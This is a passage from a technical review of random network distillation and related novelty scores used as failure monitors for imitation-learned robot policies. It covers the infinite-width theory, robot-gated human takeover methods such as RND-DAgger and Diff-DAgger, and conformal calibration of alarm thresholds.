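Zanger and colleagues prove that $\epsilon(x)$ has a Gaussian distribution over the random starting weights, with mean zero. Its variance is $2V(x)$, where

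$$V(x) = \kappa_{xx} - 2\,\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\kappa_{Xx} + \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\kappa_{XX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}$$

is the variance of an infinite ensemble. The second kernel, $\kappa$, is the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at two inputs. It describes how random networks vary before training, while $\Theta$ describes how training spreads from one input to another.

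Practical RND uses one pair of networks with $K$ outputs instead of many pairs. In the infinite-width limit these outputs are statistically independent although they share all their hidden layers. From this Zanger and colleagues derive their central equality:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\epsilon_k(x)^2 \;\overset{D}{=}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\bigl(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

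The left side is half the mean squared RND error. The right side is the sample variance of $K+1$ independently trained ensemble members, whose mean is $\bar f$. The $D$ above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, not only the same average. A pair of networks with 128 outputs would thus give an uncertainty estimate as good as an ensemble of 129.

### The factor of one half

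Zanger and colleagues are inconsistent about the factor of one half. One of their corollaries, on single-output networks, equates the expected squared RND error with the ensemble variance, but its proof sketch divides the squared error by two. The division is correct because the error is the difference between two independent random networks, each with variance $V(x)$, so its mean square is $2V(x)$.

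A separate calculation gives the same factor. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* works out the expected squared gap between an untrained linear predictor and the average of $N$ random linear targets:

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right) x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random weights. With RND's single target this is $2x^\top\Sigma x$, twice the variance of one random network.

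The missing half does not affect an alarm because the alarm's threshold scales with the scores. It would matter to someone who adds the RND score to another variance or compares it with numbers from an actual ensemble.

### How much of a score is chance

Two inputs that are equally unfamiliar do not get the same score, because the score depends on the random weights. Zanger and colleagues' result shows by how much. Half the mean squared error equals $V(x)/K$ times a chi-squared variable with $K$ degrees of freedom, which is the sum of $K$ squared standard normal variables. Its mean is $V(x)$, and its standard deviation relative to that mean is

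$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

With one output, the standard deviation of the score is 141% of its expected value, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the score is less than a tenth of its expected value. With 128 outputs, the width that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu chose, the standard deviation is 12.5% of the expected value, and nine scores in ten lie between about 80% and 121% of the expected value. With 256 outputs, the standard deviation is 8.8% of the expected value.

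An ensemble of five networks corresponds to $K = 4$, so its variance estimate has a relative standard deviation of 71%. Small ensembles therefore give noisy estimates in this idealized setting, although ensembles have the better theoretical reputation.

The spread in scores comes from the weights, which do not change once the monitor is running, so an unfamiliar view that scores 20% too low will do so every time the robot sees it. Averaging over identical frames does not help, and retraining with new random weights only gives a new set of errors.

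### A Bayesian version

The ensemble variance $V(x)$ is not a Bayesian posterior variance, because it involves two different kernels. Zanger and colleagues remove the mismatch by changing the target. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ is the sum of a part from the last layer's weights and a part from all the earlier weights. The last-layer part equals $\kappa$, the covariance of the untrained predictor. They therefore build a target whose covariance equals the other part, so that the initial gap between predictor and target has covariance $\Theta$.

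The new target is

$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_{\vartheta_0} u(x; \vartheta_0)^\top \psi^*$$

where $u(x; \vartheta_0)$ is the predictor at its starting weights $\vartheta_0$, and $\psi^*$ is a vector of independent random numbers with zeros in the places of the last layer's weights. In words, the software takes the gradient of the untrained predictor and multiplies it by random numbers. Common machine learning libraries can compute such products efficiently.

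After training against this target, the error has variance

$$\Theta_{xx} - \Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\Theta_{Xx}$$

This equals the posterior variance of an infinitely wide network whose prior has covariance $\Theta$, with no factor of two. It also equals Wang and colleagues' reconstruction error in feature space when the kernel is the neural tangent kernel. Adding the error of one randomly chosen output to an estimate of the network's mean prediction gives a random draw from the Bayesian posterior.

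If there is a single training point $x_1$ and the kernel is scaled so that every input has similarity 1 to itself, the formula gives a variance of $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the similarity between $x$ and $x_1$.

| Similarity to the training point | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 |

The score rises quickly at first. An input with a similarity of 0.9 already has about a fifth of the largest possible variance.

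In the two-cluster example, the error of a denoising autoencoder is zero halfway between the clusters. The formula gives a variance well above zero there. If each cluster has one training point, the two points have similarity 0 to each other, and the midpoint has similarity 0.5 to both, then the midpoint's variance is $1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5$. A point on the outside that has similarity 0.5 to only one cluster has a higher variance, 0.75. The nonlinearity of the RND networks matters here, because two linear networks without offsets would both return 0 at the midpoint, which lies at the origin, and so would miss it.

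### Coverage and frequency

The values in the table stay the same if the training point appears a hundred times instead of once. The copies add no new feature lists, so the projection and the variance don't change. (Duplicates leave the matrix $\Theta_{XX}$ without an inverse, but dropping them solves that.) The converged error therefore measures *coverage*, whether the data include anything similar, and does not depend on *frequency*, how often similar inputs occur.

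Zanger and colleagues leave out measurement noise to simplify their formulas, and mention that it is easy to include. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each observed value, $n$ copies of the training point leave a variance of

$$1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2}$$

At the training point, where $\rho = 1$, observation noise of variance 1 leaves a variance of $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ copies of the example. One copy leaves 0.5, three leave 0.25 and 99 leave 0.01. Repeating the example reduces the variance further only when observations are noisy. RND's target has no noise, so a single example is enough to learn its value at that point exactly.

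For a robot monitor, the difference matters most when a situation is rare but present in the nominal data. If one demonstration in fifty contains a fumbled grasp that the operator then corrected, a fully converged RND monitor scores those frames as low as the frames that all fifty demonstrations share. But human actions are noisy, and one example may not be enough to teach a policy the correction. The monitor would then fail to flag a state for which the policy has too little data.

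If training stops early, the distillation error still depends on how often an input appeared in the training data. Suppose one input fills 100 frames and an unrelated one fills a single frame, with the loss summed over frames and a step size of 0.005. Each training step halves the gap between predictor and target on the common input but shrinks it by only 0.5% on the rare one. After 100 steps, the rare input keeps 61% of its original gap, while the common input has practically none. After 2,000 steps, both gaps are negligible. Training length therefore determines how much the score reflects frequency rather than only coverage, yet few descriptions of robot monitors specify it.

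Burda and colleagues used an MNIST experiment to show that distillation error falls as the number of training examples of a digit grows. The added images were all different, so they also improved coverage of the digit, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of examples.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* treats the loss of frequency as a defect, since exploration methods want a bonus close to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its remedy is to put noise back into the target. It keeps $N$ random targets, and whenever an input comes up in training, the software picks one of their outputs at random for the predictor to match. After $n$ occurrences the best possible prediction $f_*(x)$ is the average of $n$ random picks. If $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the $N$ outputs and $B_2(x)$ is the mean of their squares, then

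$$\frac{f_*(x)^2 - \mu(x)^2}{B_2(x) - \mu(x)^2}$$

equals $1/n$ on average. The estimate is very noisy when $n$ is small, so the method adds it to an ordinary distillation error, which is more dependable for rare inputs.

After training, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the bonuses and $1/\sqrt{n}$ was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for the new method, where lower is closer. Each average had a spread of about 0.04, which makes the improvement less certain. The gap was clearer before training, when the bonus should be the same everywhere. The divergence from a uniform bonus was then 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for the new method.

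Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the random targets with an even simpler source of noise, coin flips worth +1 or −1. The mean is then 0, the mean square is 1, and the formula reduces to the squared prediction. For an input that came up four times with flips of +1, +1, −1 and +1, the best prediction is 0.5, which squares to 1/4. Other flips could give 0 or 1, but the average over all possible flips is 1/4. They report that their method recovers true visit counts significantly better than earlier methods.

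A robot failure monitor can measure a mix of coverage and frequency. Coverage suits tasks where one clean example is enough to act on, and frequency suits tasks where demonstrators disagree. In the usual RND recipe, the number of training steps unintentionally sets the balance between the two.

### From infinite to ordinary networks

Zanger and colleagues tested their equality on real two-layer networks. They compared the variance of an ensemble of 512 networks, which learned a simple polynomial function, with the error of a single RND pair with 512 outputs. They trained on 10 points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and made the comparison on 5,000 others. As the layers became wider, the average squared difference between the variance and the error fell sharply, and the two became more strongly correlated and closer in scale. The same happened for the Bayesian versions. A small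 difference should remain at any width, because with 512 samples each estimate still has a random spread of about 6%.

This confirms the mathematics at widths that people use, but only on ten points in three dimensions. A robot's problem is far more complex, with thousands of observation embeddings of hundreds of dimensions each.

Several of the theory's assumptions also fail in practice. It assumes that the predictor trains forever, on all the data at once, in infinitely small steps, whereas Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's predictor takes four steps with the Adam optimizer after each round of data collection. It assumes a fixed dataset, which suits a failure monitor better than exploration, where the data change as the agent learns. It also assumes that the $K$ outputs are independent. When a network computes 128 outputs from 256 shared hidden units, the errors on different outputs can be correlated,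 which would make the chance spread larger than 12.5%.

The most important assumption is that the network does not learn features. In the infinite-width limit the kernel never changes, so training does not affect which inputs the network treats as similar, whereas in ordinary networks it does. A network that learns to steer a gripper may come to represent two differently colored tablecloths the same way because color never helped it predict an action. An ensemble of such networks might then make matching predictions for a tablecloth of a new color. Training a predictor to match a random target does not similarly encourage it to ignore color. Zanger and colleagues say it is an open question how far their equalities carry over to networks that learn features.

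Even if the equalities held exactly, they would relate RND to an ensemble of networks with the same design as RND's. A large policy has a different kernel, so the equalities do not imply that a pair of small networks reproduces the disagreement among several copies of that policy.

### The dispute over states and actions

A monitor may score the robot's observation and planned action together, since the robot can plan a strange movement even in a familiar scene. Researchers disagreed about whether distillation error works as a score for such pairs in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience without letting it practice. The agent must avoid actions that the recordings do not cover, because it cannot discover that its estimates for them are wrong. One remedy subtracts a novelty score from the estimated value of each action.

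Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, found RND too weak to distinguish recorded actions from altered ones. They trained the predictor on state-action pairs recorded while a mediocre policy controlled a simulated two-legged walker. They then scored the recorded actions and three altered sets: the same actions shuffled among states, uniformly random actions, and recorded actions with added Gaussian noise. The histograms of RND scores for the recorded and altered actions were nearly the same.

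On the same data, reconstruction error separated the two. Rezaeifar and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the state and action into 12 numbers, and its decoder receives those numbers together with the state and has to reproduce only the action:

$$b(s, a) = \beta\,\lVert a - \hat a(s, a) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat a$ is the reconstructed action and $\beta$ is a scale. The error was mostly higher for the altered actions, and it grew with the amount of added noise. This design asks whether the action suits the state and wastes no effort on reproducing the state itself. Rezaeifar and colleagues suspected that RND works for images because random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features from them, and that no such help exists for lists of joint angles and torques.

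Two years later, *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* repeated the experiment on the same walker data and got a very different result. RND separated the recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained value networks, which estimate an action's future reward. Both RND networks had four layers and took the concatenated state and action as input.

The researchers looked for the cause in the earlier study's published code and found one difference. Its predictor had two fewer layers than its target. Such a predictor may have a high error even on the recorded actions, which would make them hard to distinguish from the altered ones. For this reason, Ciosek and colleagues had advised making the predictor's capacity at least comparable to the target's. The explanation remains unproved because the 2021 paper does not list the settings that produced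 its published figure.

Too much predictor capacity can also make novelty harder to detect. With low-dimensional states, the researchers found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes generalized to unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the error on those inputs. They therefore made the two networks similar in size, although Burda and colleagues and Ciosek and colleagues had given the predictor extra layers.

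The repeated experiment is the better evidence on whether RND can tell recorded actions from altered ones, because one working configuration is enough to show that it can. It does not reverse the comparison between distillation error and reconstruction error, because the 2023 study compared RND with the ensemble and did not run the autoencoder again. The only direct comparison on these data therefore involves an RND that was probably at a disadvantage. Both studies also judged separation by looking at histograms and used crude alterations. A policy about to fail rarely issues uniformly random commands, and a grasp that is a few millimeters off would be a much harder test.

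Performance on the learning task itself supports the view that RND can replace an ensemble. After the researchers changed how the target combines state and action, their RND agent averaged 85.2 points on 18 simulated locomotion datasets. Three ensemble methods, using up to 500, 50 and 20 value networks respectively, averaged 84.4, 85.2 and 85.7. On harder maze tasks, the RND agent averaged 76.6, while two ensemble methods averaged 65.2 and 83.6.

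The results also depended on network design, as the theory would predict, because a network's architecture determines its kernel. With the target held fixed, the agent's average score on six datasets ranged from 67.3 to 99.9, depending on which of four ways the predictor used to combine state and action.

RND did better than reconstruction error as an exploration bonus in the games Burda and colleagues tested, but the two performed about equally well in Wang and colleagues' imitation tasks. Network design seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two errors.

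### What the labels would add

No formula for the distillation error includes the demonstrated actions. The target network is random, the predictor learns only to match it, and the kernels depend on the inputs and the architecture. In Zanger and colleagues' limit, a deep ensemble's variance also does not depend on the actions, because they change the ensemble's average prediction but not its spread.

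Distillation error measures how much an input differs from the nominal data under the networks' kernel. Suppose two robots learn from identical camera images of colored blocks, one to sort the blocks by color and the other to stack them in any order. RND monitors trained on those images from the same random weights would be identical, so they would give a purple block the same score for both robots. But the sorting robot has not learned where to put it, while the stacking robot can carry on. More nominal data of this kind would not make the error reflect that color matters to only one of the tasks.

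When the input includes the action, as in the walker experiments, the score can reflect an unusual combination of scene and movement. The score still does not show whether a different movement would have worked as well.

The labels can affect the score indirectly, through the choice of input. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu score 720 numbers computed by the policy's own action network, which learned from demonstrated actions. If that network has learned to discard color, a new color cannot raise the score. The monitor therefore misses whatever the network discards, including information the policy should have used.

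## Asking a human to take over in unfamiliar states

When a novelty score rises, the robot can ask a person to take over. The person controls the robot until it recovers, and the recording is added to the training data. This process is called *interactive imitation learning*. Its original form, DAgger, requires an expert to provide the action for every state the policy visits. In human-gated versions, the expert acts only when necessary but has to watch the robot constantly. In robot-gated versions, software monitors the robot instead, so one person could supervise several robots.

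The software has to decide when to call the human expert and when to give control back to the policy. It could compare the policy's action with the expert's, as the earlier method Ensemble-DAgger does, but then the expert must keep acting while the policy is in control. People also act differently in the same situation, so the policy can disagree with the expert without being wrong. The software can compute a novelty score without any action from the expert.

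### Stopping a robot in a simulated kitchen

Wong, Tung and colleagues (2021), in *Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation*, built the part of a human-takeover system that detects problems. Their simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, carried a bowl between a table, sink, dishwasher and dresser. An experienced operator and several novices controlled it with a smartphone to record demonstrations of five tasks.

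Their detector is a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses an observation together with one from $H$ steps earlier, and the decoder reconstructs the later observation from that code and the earlier observation. A high reconstruction error means the later observation is unlikely given the earlier one. For example, an empty gripper is normal at the start of a task but abnormal right after the gripper held the bowl.

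When the error first exceeds a threshold, the robot moves its arm to a default pose and tries again. If the error stays high or too many alarms follow, the attempt ends. Wong and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask for help at this point, but no person took part in their tests.

Replaying each interrupted attempt in the simulator without the detector showed whether it would have failed. With the experienced operator's demonstrations, recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of alarms that were justified) were both 86% to 100% across the five tasks. The policies failed about half the time, which makes high precision easier to reach. On the dishwasher-unloading task, the policy failed in 63% of attempts, so an alarm that always sounded would have had a precision of 63%. The detector's precision on that task was 86%, which implies that it flagged more than a quarter of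 the successes.

The detector's benefit is that the robot stops moving when it is in an unfamiliar state. Stopping did not raise average success, which was 47% without the detector and 46% with it.

The detector did worse with the novices' demonstrations, and recall fell to 44% on the dishwasher task and 59% on one of the others. Wong and colleagues think the novices' noisier driving covered more states, which made real errors harder to distinguish. They also tried four other signals, including the probability that the policy assigned to its own action. Reconstruction error worked best overall, although they had tuned the thresholds for the other signals on a single task.

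### Calling for help and giving control back

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) presents RND-DAgger, which lets the policy act until the distillation error exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. An expert then takes over until the error has stayed at or below $\lambda$ for $W$ consecutive steps. Only the expert's steps enter the dataset. After each round, the method retrains the policy and the RND predictor on all the data.

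$W$ sets the *minimum demonstration time*. Without it, the policy gets control back as soon as the error falls below the threshold, often before the expert has finished the correction, and may call the expert again moments later. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, removing the minimum raised the number of handovers from 708 to 1,985 with little change in the final reward. In a racing game that took ten actions per second, the best setting was 30 steps, or three seconds.

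The racing score also uses the previous ten steps, because a car close to a wall is at risk of crashing only if it is heading toward it. But adding history to the running robot's score lowered the reward from 2,490 to 2,172.

Biré and colleagues compared RND-DAgger with several alternatives on the racing game, a 3D maze and HalfCheetah. Ensemble-DAgger calls the expert when several policies disagree with each other or with the expert. Lazy-DAgger relies on disagreement with the expert, with one threshold for giving the expert control and another for returning it to the policy. Computer programs served as the expert, and the table gives averages over eight runs. Success is the share of laps completed or goals reached.

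| Method | Racing success | Racing handovers | Maze success | Maze handovers | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.883 | – | 0.367 | – | 2,455 | – |
| Lazy-DAgger | 0.939 | 3,437 | 0.575 | 1,238 | 2,314 | 312 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 0.952 | 2,785 | 0.626 | 2,871 | 2,489 | 1,452 |
| Ensemble-DAgger with minimum time | 0.935 | 77 | 0.707 | 2,034 | 2,502 | 315 |
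| RND-DAgger | 0.944 | 368 | 0.717 | 1,214 | 2,490 | 708 |

RND-DAgger succeeds in the maze more often than Ensemble-DAgger, but the gap nearly disappears when Ensemble-DAgger also has a minimum demonstration time. Even then, RND-DAgger needed 27 minutes of expert action in the maze, while Ensemble-DAgger needed 80 because it requires the expert's action at every step. In the racing game the difference was much smaller, 28 minutes against 30. HalfCheetah is a weak test of learning, since behavior cloning alone did about as well as the interactive methods.

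Biré and colleagues also compared RND-DAgger with human-gated DAgger in the racing game, using a human expert. The two methods performed similarly with a similar number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the expert's time. Nobody had to watch between requests for help, so the game could run faster then. A policy on a physical robot cannot run faster than real time, though the person could do something else while waiting.

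The state in all three tasks consists of at most 137 numbers, and Biré and colleagues warn that camera images with random or distracting content could be harder. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested an adapted version on two real, camera-guided arms that had to open the lid of a box. They shifted the box by 5 cm in ten attempts, which caused the grasp to fail, and left it in place in ten others.

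RND-DAgger called for help after 80% of the failures, but only 16% of its calls in the disturbed attempts were valid. It also interrupted nine of the ten undisturbed attempts. With $W = 5$ it never returned control at the right moment. With $W = 30$ it returned control at 75% of the right moments, but also at many wrong ones.

Tang and Zhi blame the single threshold. Once the policy regains control, a small rise in the score crosses the same threshold and triggers another call to the operator, and a longer $W$ only delays this. This explains the repeated handovers, but not why undisturbed attempts triggered a first call. The threshold followed Biré and colleagues' rule of twice the mean score on the training data, which does not account for how widely normal scores vary.

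*AutoIntervene* itself does not use RND. It searches successful demonstrations for similar camera views and compares the policy's planned action chunk with the actions recorded there. It sets separate thresholds for calling for help and returning control, and it made no mistakes in the same test. The action comparison matters because a scene can look familiar again before the policy is ready to act in it. When Tang and Zhi removed the comparison, the system still called for help after 90% of failures but returned control correctly at only 56% of the opportunities.

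Two rounds of training with *AutoIntervene* raised average success across seven tasks from 31% to 80%, using about 123 seconds of operator control per task. When people decided when to switch control, success reached 69% with 180 seconds of operator control.

### Reconstructing the action

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, score the planned action and need no extra network, because training a diffusion policy already involves a suitable error. Their software takes the action sequence $a$ that the policy has just generated and mixes it with fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

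$$x = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the noise level $t$ rises. The policy network receives $x$, the noise level and the current observation $o$, and predicts a set combination of noise and action. An estimate $\hat a$ of the clean action follows from the prediction by arithmetic, and the *denoising loss* works out to

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha_t}\,\lVert a - \hat a(x, t, o) \rVert^2$$

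The denoising loss is a reconstruction error with noise in place of the bottleneck. The network has to restore the action, using the observation only as context, much like the conditional autoencoder that Rezaeifar and colleagues used to detect unusual actions. The final score averages the loss over 512 random samples of noise and noise level.

A diffusion policy's reconstruction error is useful for deciding when to ask for help if the demonstrations contain several good solutions. When some go clockwise around an obstacle and others counterclockwise, members of an ensemble may pick different sides, and their disagreement looks like uncertainty. A diffusion policy can reconstruct either path well. Lee and colleagues confirmed this on a two-dimensional example, where the loss was low at the fork and high away from the demonstrated paths. However, the same network is used to generate the action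 and compute the error, so it could produce a wrong action in an unfamiliar scene and still reconstruct it accurately.

The system asks the expert to take over when the loss exceeds a quantile of the training losses, usually the 99th percentile, on one or two consecutive checks. The expert then finishes the task, so the system needs no rule for returning control, but the expert also has to do any easy steps that remain.

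Lee and colleagues tested failure prediction on four simulated setups of stacking, pushing and plugging in a charger. Their reported true positive and true negative rates give Diff-DAgger an average balanced accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.49 for an ensemble of five policies and 0.50 for ThriftyDAgger, which combines ensemble disagreement with a learned estimate of risk. All methods used the same quantile and patience settings, which may not have suited the ensembles. In one attempt, Diff-DAgger called for help when the charger slipped in the gripper after 9.1 seconds, while in a separate attempt ThriftyDAgger called only after dropping the charger at 14.7 seconds.

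The comparison of task success gave every method the same number of expert demonstrations, so it measures how useful the demonstrations were, not how much expert time the method saved. With camera input, the final policy plugged in the charger in 84% of attempts, compared with 49% for behavior cloning and 37% for Ensemble-DAgger. On real robots, with 20 attempts each, stacking succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 60% for behavior cloning, and putting bread in a toaster succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 80%. The method also saved computing time. A full update on the pushing task took 0.54 hours, while the ensemble took 7.8 times as long.

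A later test on a real arm was less favorable. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) used Diff-DAgger with a pretrained vision-language-action model and found that it often interrupted successful attempts, especially in early rounds. After two rounds of training, the success rate had risen from 20% to 40% on one task and by five percentage points on two others, and had fallen from 35% to 30% on the fourth. Each rate is based on 20 attempts, so a five-point change is a difference of one attempt.

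### Refitting the score after each round

After a rescue, the states that triggered the call become part of the nominal data, so their distillation error falls and the robot should not call the expert again for the same problem. But one rescue can provide enough data to lower the predictor's error without providing enough for the policy to learn to handle those states. The robot then stops calling for help while it still fails.

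Wong and colleagues swapped in a different dishwasher, dresser and sink, then fine-tuned both the policy and its autoencoder-based failure detector on about 20 new demonstrations per task. The detector still caught 64% to 100% of failures, but turning it on now also lowered success rates, from 24% to 11% on one task and from 40% to 24% on another.

The threshold may have to change too. Biré and colleagues recompute it from the training data before each session. Lee and colleagues have to recompute theirs because every policy update changes the denoising loss. Tang and Zhi rebuild their store of demonstrations with the new encoder and recompute the thresholds on six held-out demonstrations.

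Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, argue for setting the threshold once. Their score is the distance to the $K$-th nearest expert state, and their threshold is a quantile of the scores of states that the first policy visits. If they recomputed a 95th percentile every round, about 5% of states would always lie above it, so the expert would get just as many requests after the policy improved. With a fixed threshold, requests become rarer as the data grow and the policy improves. In simulated robot tasks, the method needed up to 96% fewer expert labels than DAgger and up to 65% fewer than other active methods.

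Their argument applies to thresholds based on what the current policy visits. With a threshold based on demonstrations, the rate of calls can fall as the policy's states come to resemble the demonstrations. A fixed threshold also needs a score whose scale stays the same, such as the distance between states. Denoising losses and distances between embeddings from a retrained encoder do not keep the same scale. *ASkDAgger* (2025) takes a middle course by fitting a trend to past uncertainty values and using it to adjust old values to the current policy.

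Firouzkouhi and colleagues also object that RND-DAgger needs a threshold tuned for each task. But in Biré and colleagues' search, the best threshold was twice the mean for all three tasks, although the best $W$ and network sizes differed.

Recalibration on a physical robot takes up robot time. In simulation, Li and colleagues collected 50 new rollouts after every round to recalibrate three competing monitors. On the real arm they could collect only 20, found the calibration highly unstable and left these monitors out. Their own system avoids refitting by using a separate pretrained model that estimates task progress from video. It calls the expert when progress drops or stalls, though it can take several seconds to detect repeated failed grasps.

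If a predictor also matches its target outside the training data, more rounds of retraining do not fix it. To prevent this, *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random target network with random Fourier features, which are sums of waves whose range of frequencies the designer controls. This improved novelty detection in reinforcement learning experiments, but the paper did not test it for handovers to a human.

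### Learning the right moment from the expert

An alarm meant to prevent damage should come early, but one meant to collect training data can come too early, because the expert then demonstrates things the robot already does well. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TimelyDAgger* on a simulated drawer task with an unfamiliar grasp. They gave the policy the same number of expert actions each time and varied only when the expert took over. After training, the policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. Very late takeovers are also a problem, because the expert starts only after the robot has left the intended path.

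*TimelyDAgger* uses linear reconstruction error. Its input $z$ is the vector that a vision-language-action model passes from its language and vision part to the part that generates movements. The software fits principal components to these vectors from successful demonstrations, then scores a new vector by how much of it the components cannot reproduce. Like the linear autoencoder's score, this score misses novelty along the retained directions.

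The expert's first actions then adjust the threshold $\gamma$ for later attempts:

$$\gamma_{i+1} = \gamma_i\, e^{-\beta y_i}$$

If the expert first has to undo the robot's last movement, the robot asked for help too late, so $y_i = 1$ and the threshold falls. If the expert does what the policy would have done, the robot asked too early, so $y_i = -1$ and the threshold rises. Otherwise $y_i = 0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of each change.

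Zhao, Li and colleagues tested 15 combinations of tasks and models in simulation, again giving every method the same number of expert actions. Their system had the highest success rate after training in 13. On one cube-stacking task it reached 81%, compared with 34% for Diff-DAgger and 49% for training on complete demonstrations. A program played the expert, and in the "human-gated" comparison it took over only after a predefined failure, which a watchful person might have anticipated. *TimelyDAgger* also did better than complete demonstrations and human-gated takeovers on a real robot that had to insert a cable into a displaced board. This evidence is weaker because the team reported selected sequences of 30 consecutive attempts.

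## Setting the alarm threshold

RND-DAgger sets its threshold at twice the mean distillation error on the training data. Rules like this are easy to apply, but an operator cannot use them to predict how often the alarm will interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. The scores don't help either, because their units are arbitrary. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe this as a general weakness of anomaly detectors, which rank inputs well but produce scores with no statistical meaning. *Conformal prediction* gives a new score statistical meaning by ranking it among the scores of rollouts known to be successful.

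### The highest score of each rollout

The false-alarm rate that matters to an operator is the share of successful rollouts in which the alarm sounds at least once. It can be much higher than the rate at a single step. If each step of a successful rollout had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the alarm would sound in about 39% of successful 50-step rollouts. Successive camera images look alike, so the real figure is lower, by an amount that depends on how strongly the scores are correlated.

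The usual solution is to reduce each calibration rollout $i$ to its highest score,

$$m_i = \max_t \, s(x^{(i)}_t)$$

The alarm sounds during a rollout exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold. *Split conformal prediction* fits the score on one set of data, computes the maxima for $n$ other successful rollouts, and sorts them. For a permitted false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the maximum with rank

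$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 rollouts and a rate of 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest maximum.

The formula contains $n+1$ because the new rollout is ranked together with the $n = 50$ calibration rollouts. If it comes from the same distribution as them, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the 49th smallest calibration maximum only if it is one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. The uncorrected 95th percentile of the 50 calibration maxima is the 48th smallest, and using it as the threshold would raise the probability to 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% limit.

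This argument assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the rollouts carries no information. The score's distribution can have any shape, and the argument works for any score, good or bad.

Hennhöfer and colleagues express the same rule as a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : m_i \ge m\}}{n+1}$$

where $m$ is the new rollout's maximum so far and the alarm sounds when $p \le \delta$. An operator can interpret a p-value of 0.04 without knowing anything about the networks, which is not true of a distillation error of 0.37.

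### How many rollouts a false-alarm rate needs

With 10 calibration rollouts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th smallest of the ten maxima. Because there are only ten, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds. The best finite threshold is the highest of the ten, which a new successful rollout exceeds with probability 1/11, or 9.1%.

| Rollouts ranked | Lowest attainable false-alarm rate | Threshold for a 5% rate |
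|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | none |
| 10 | 9.1% | none |
| 19 | 5.0% | 19th smallest |
| 25 | 3.8% | 25th smallest |
| 50 | 2.0% | 49th smallest |
| 99 | 1.0% | 95th smallest |

Tests on physical robots often use fewer rollouts than these numbers require. Römer and colleagues average their results over ten false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, but they collected only 10 rollouts for each real task, so the exact formula gives a finite threshold only at the 10% rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also uses 10 rollouts on its real robot and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, but 10 rollouts are too few to keep false alarms to 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which monitors robots by tracking the objects in a scene, uses the uncorrected percentile and therefore describes its false-alarm rate as approximate.

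Ten rollouts can give a rate of exactly 5%. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, prove that a smoothed version, which adds a random number to the ranking, attains any chosen rate. When a new rollout scores higher than all ten calibration rollouts, this version raises the alarm with probability 0.55, because 0.55 × 1/11 = 5%. But this randomization would also miss 45% of the failures that score higher than every calibration rollout.

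A robot's false-alarm rate can exceed the 5% limit even when the threshold is computed correctly, because the limit holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, and a deployed robot has just one. With 50 rollouts and the 49th smallest maximum as the threshold, the robot's long-run false-alarm rate will be above 5% for about 28% of calibration sets, and above 10% for about 3%. With 10 rollouts and the highest maximum as the threshold, it will be above 20% for about 11% of sets. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* cites this as a reason its measured false-alarm rates don't exactly respect the limit.

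### Thresholds that change during a rollout

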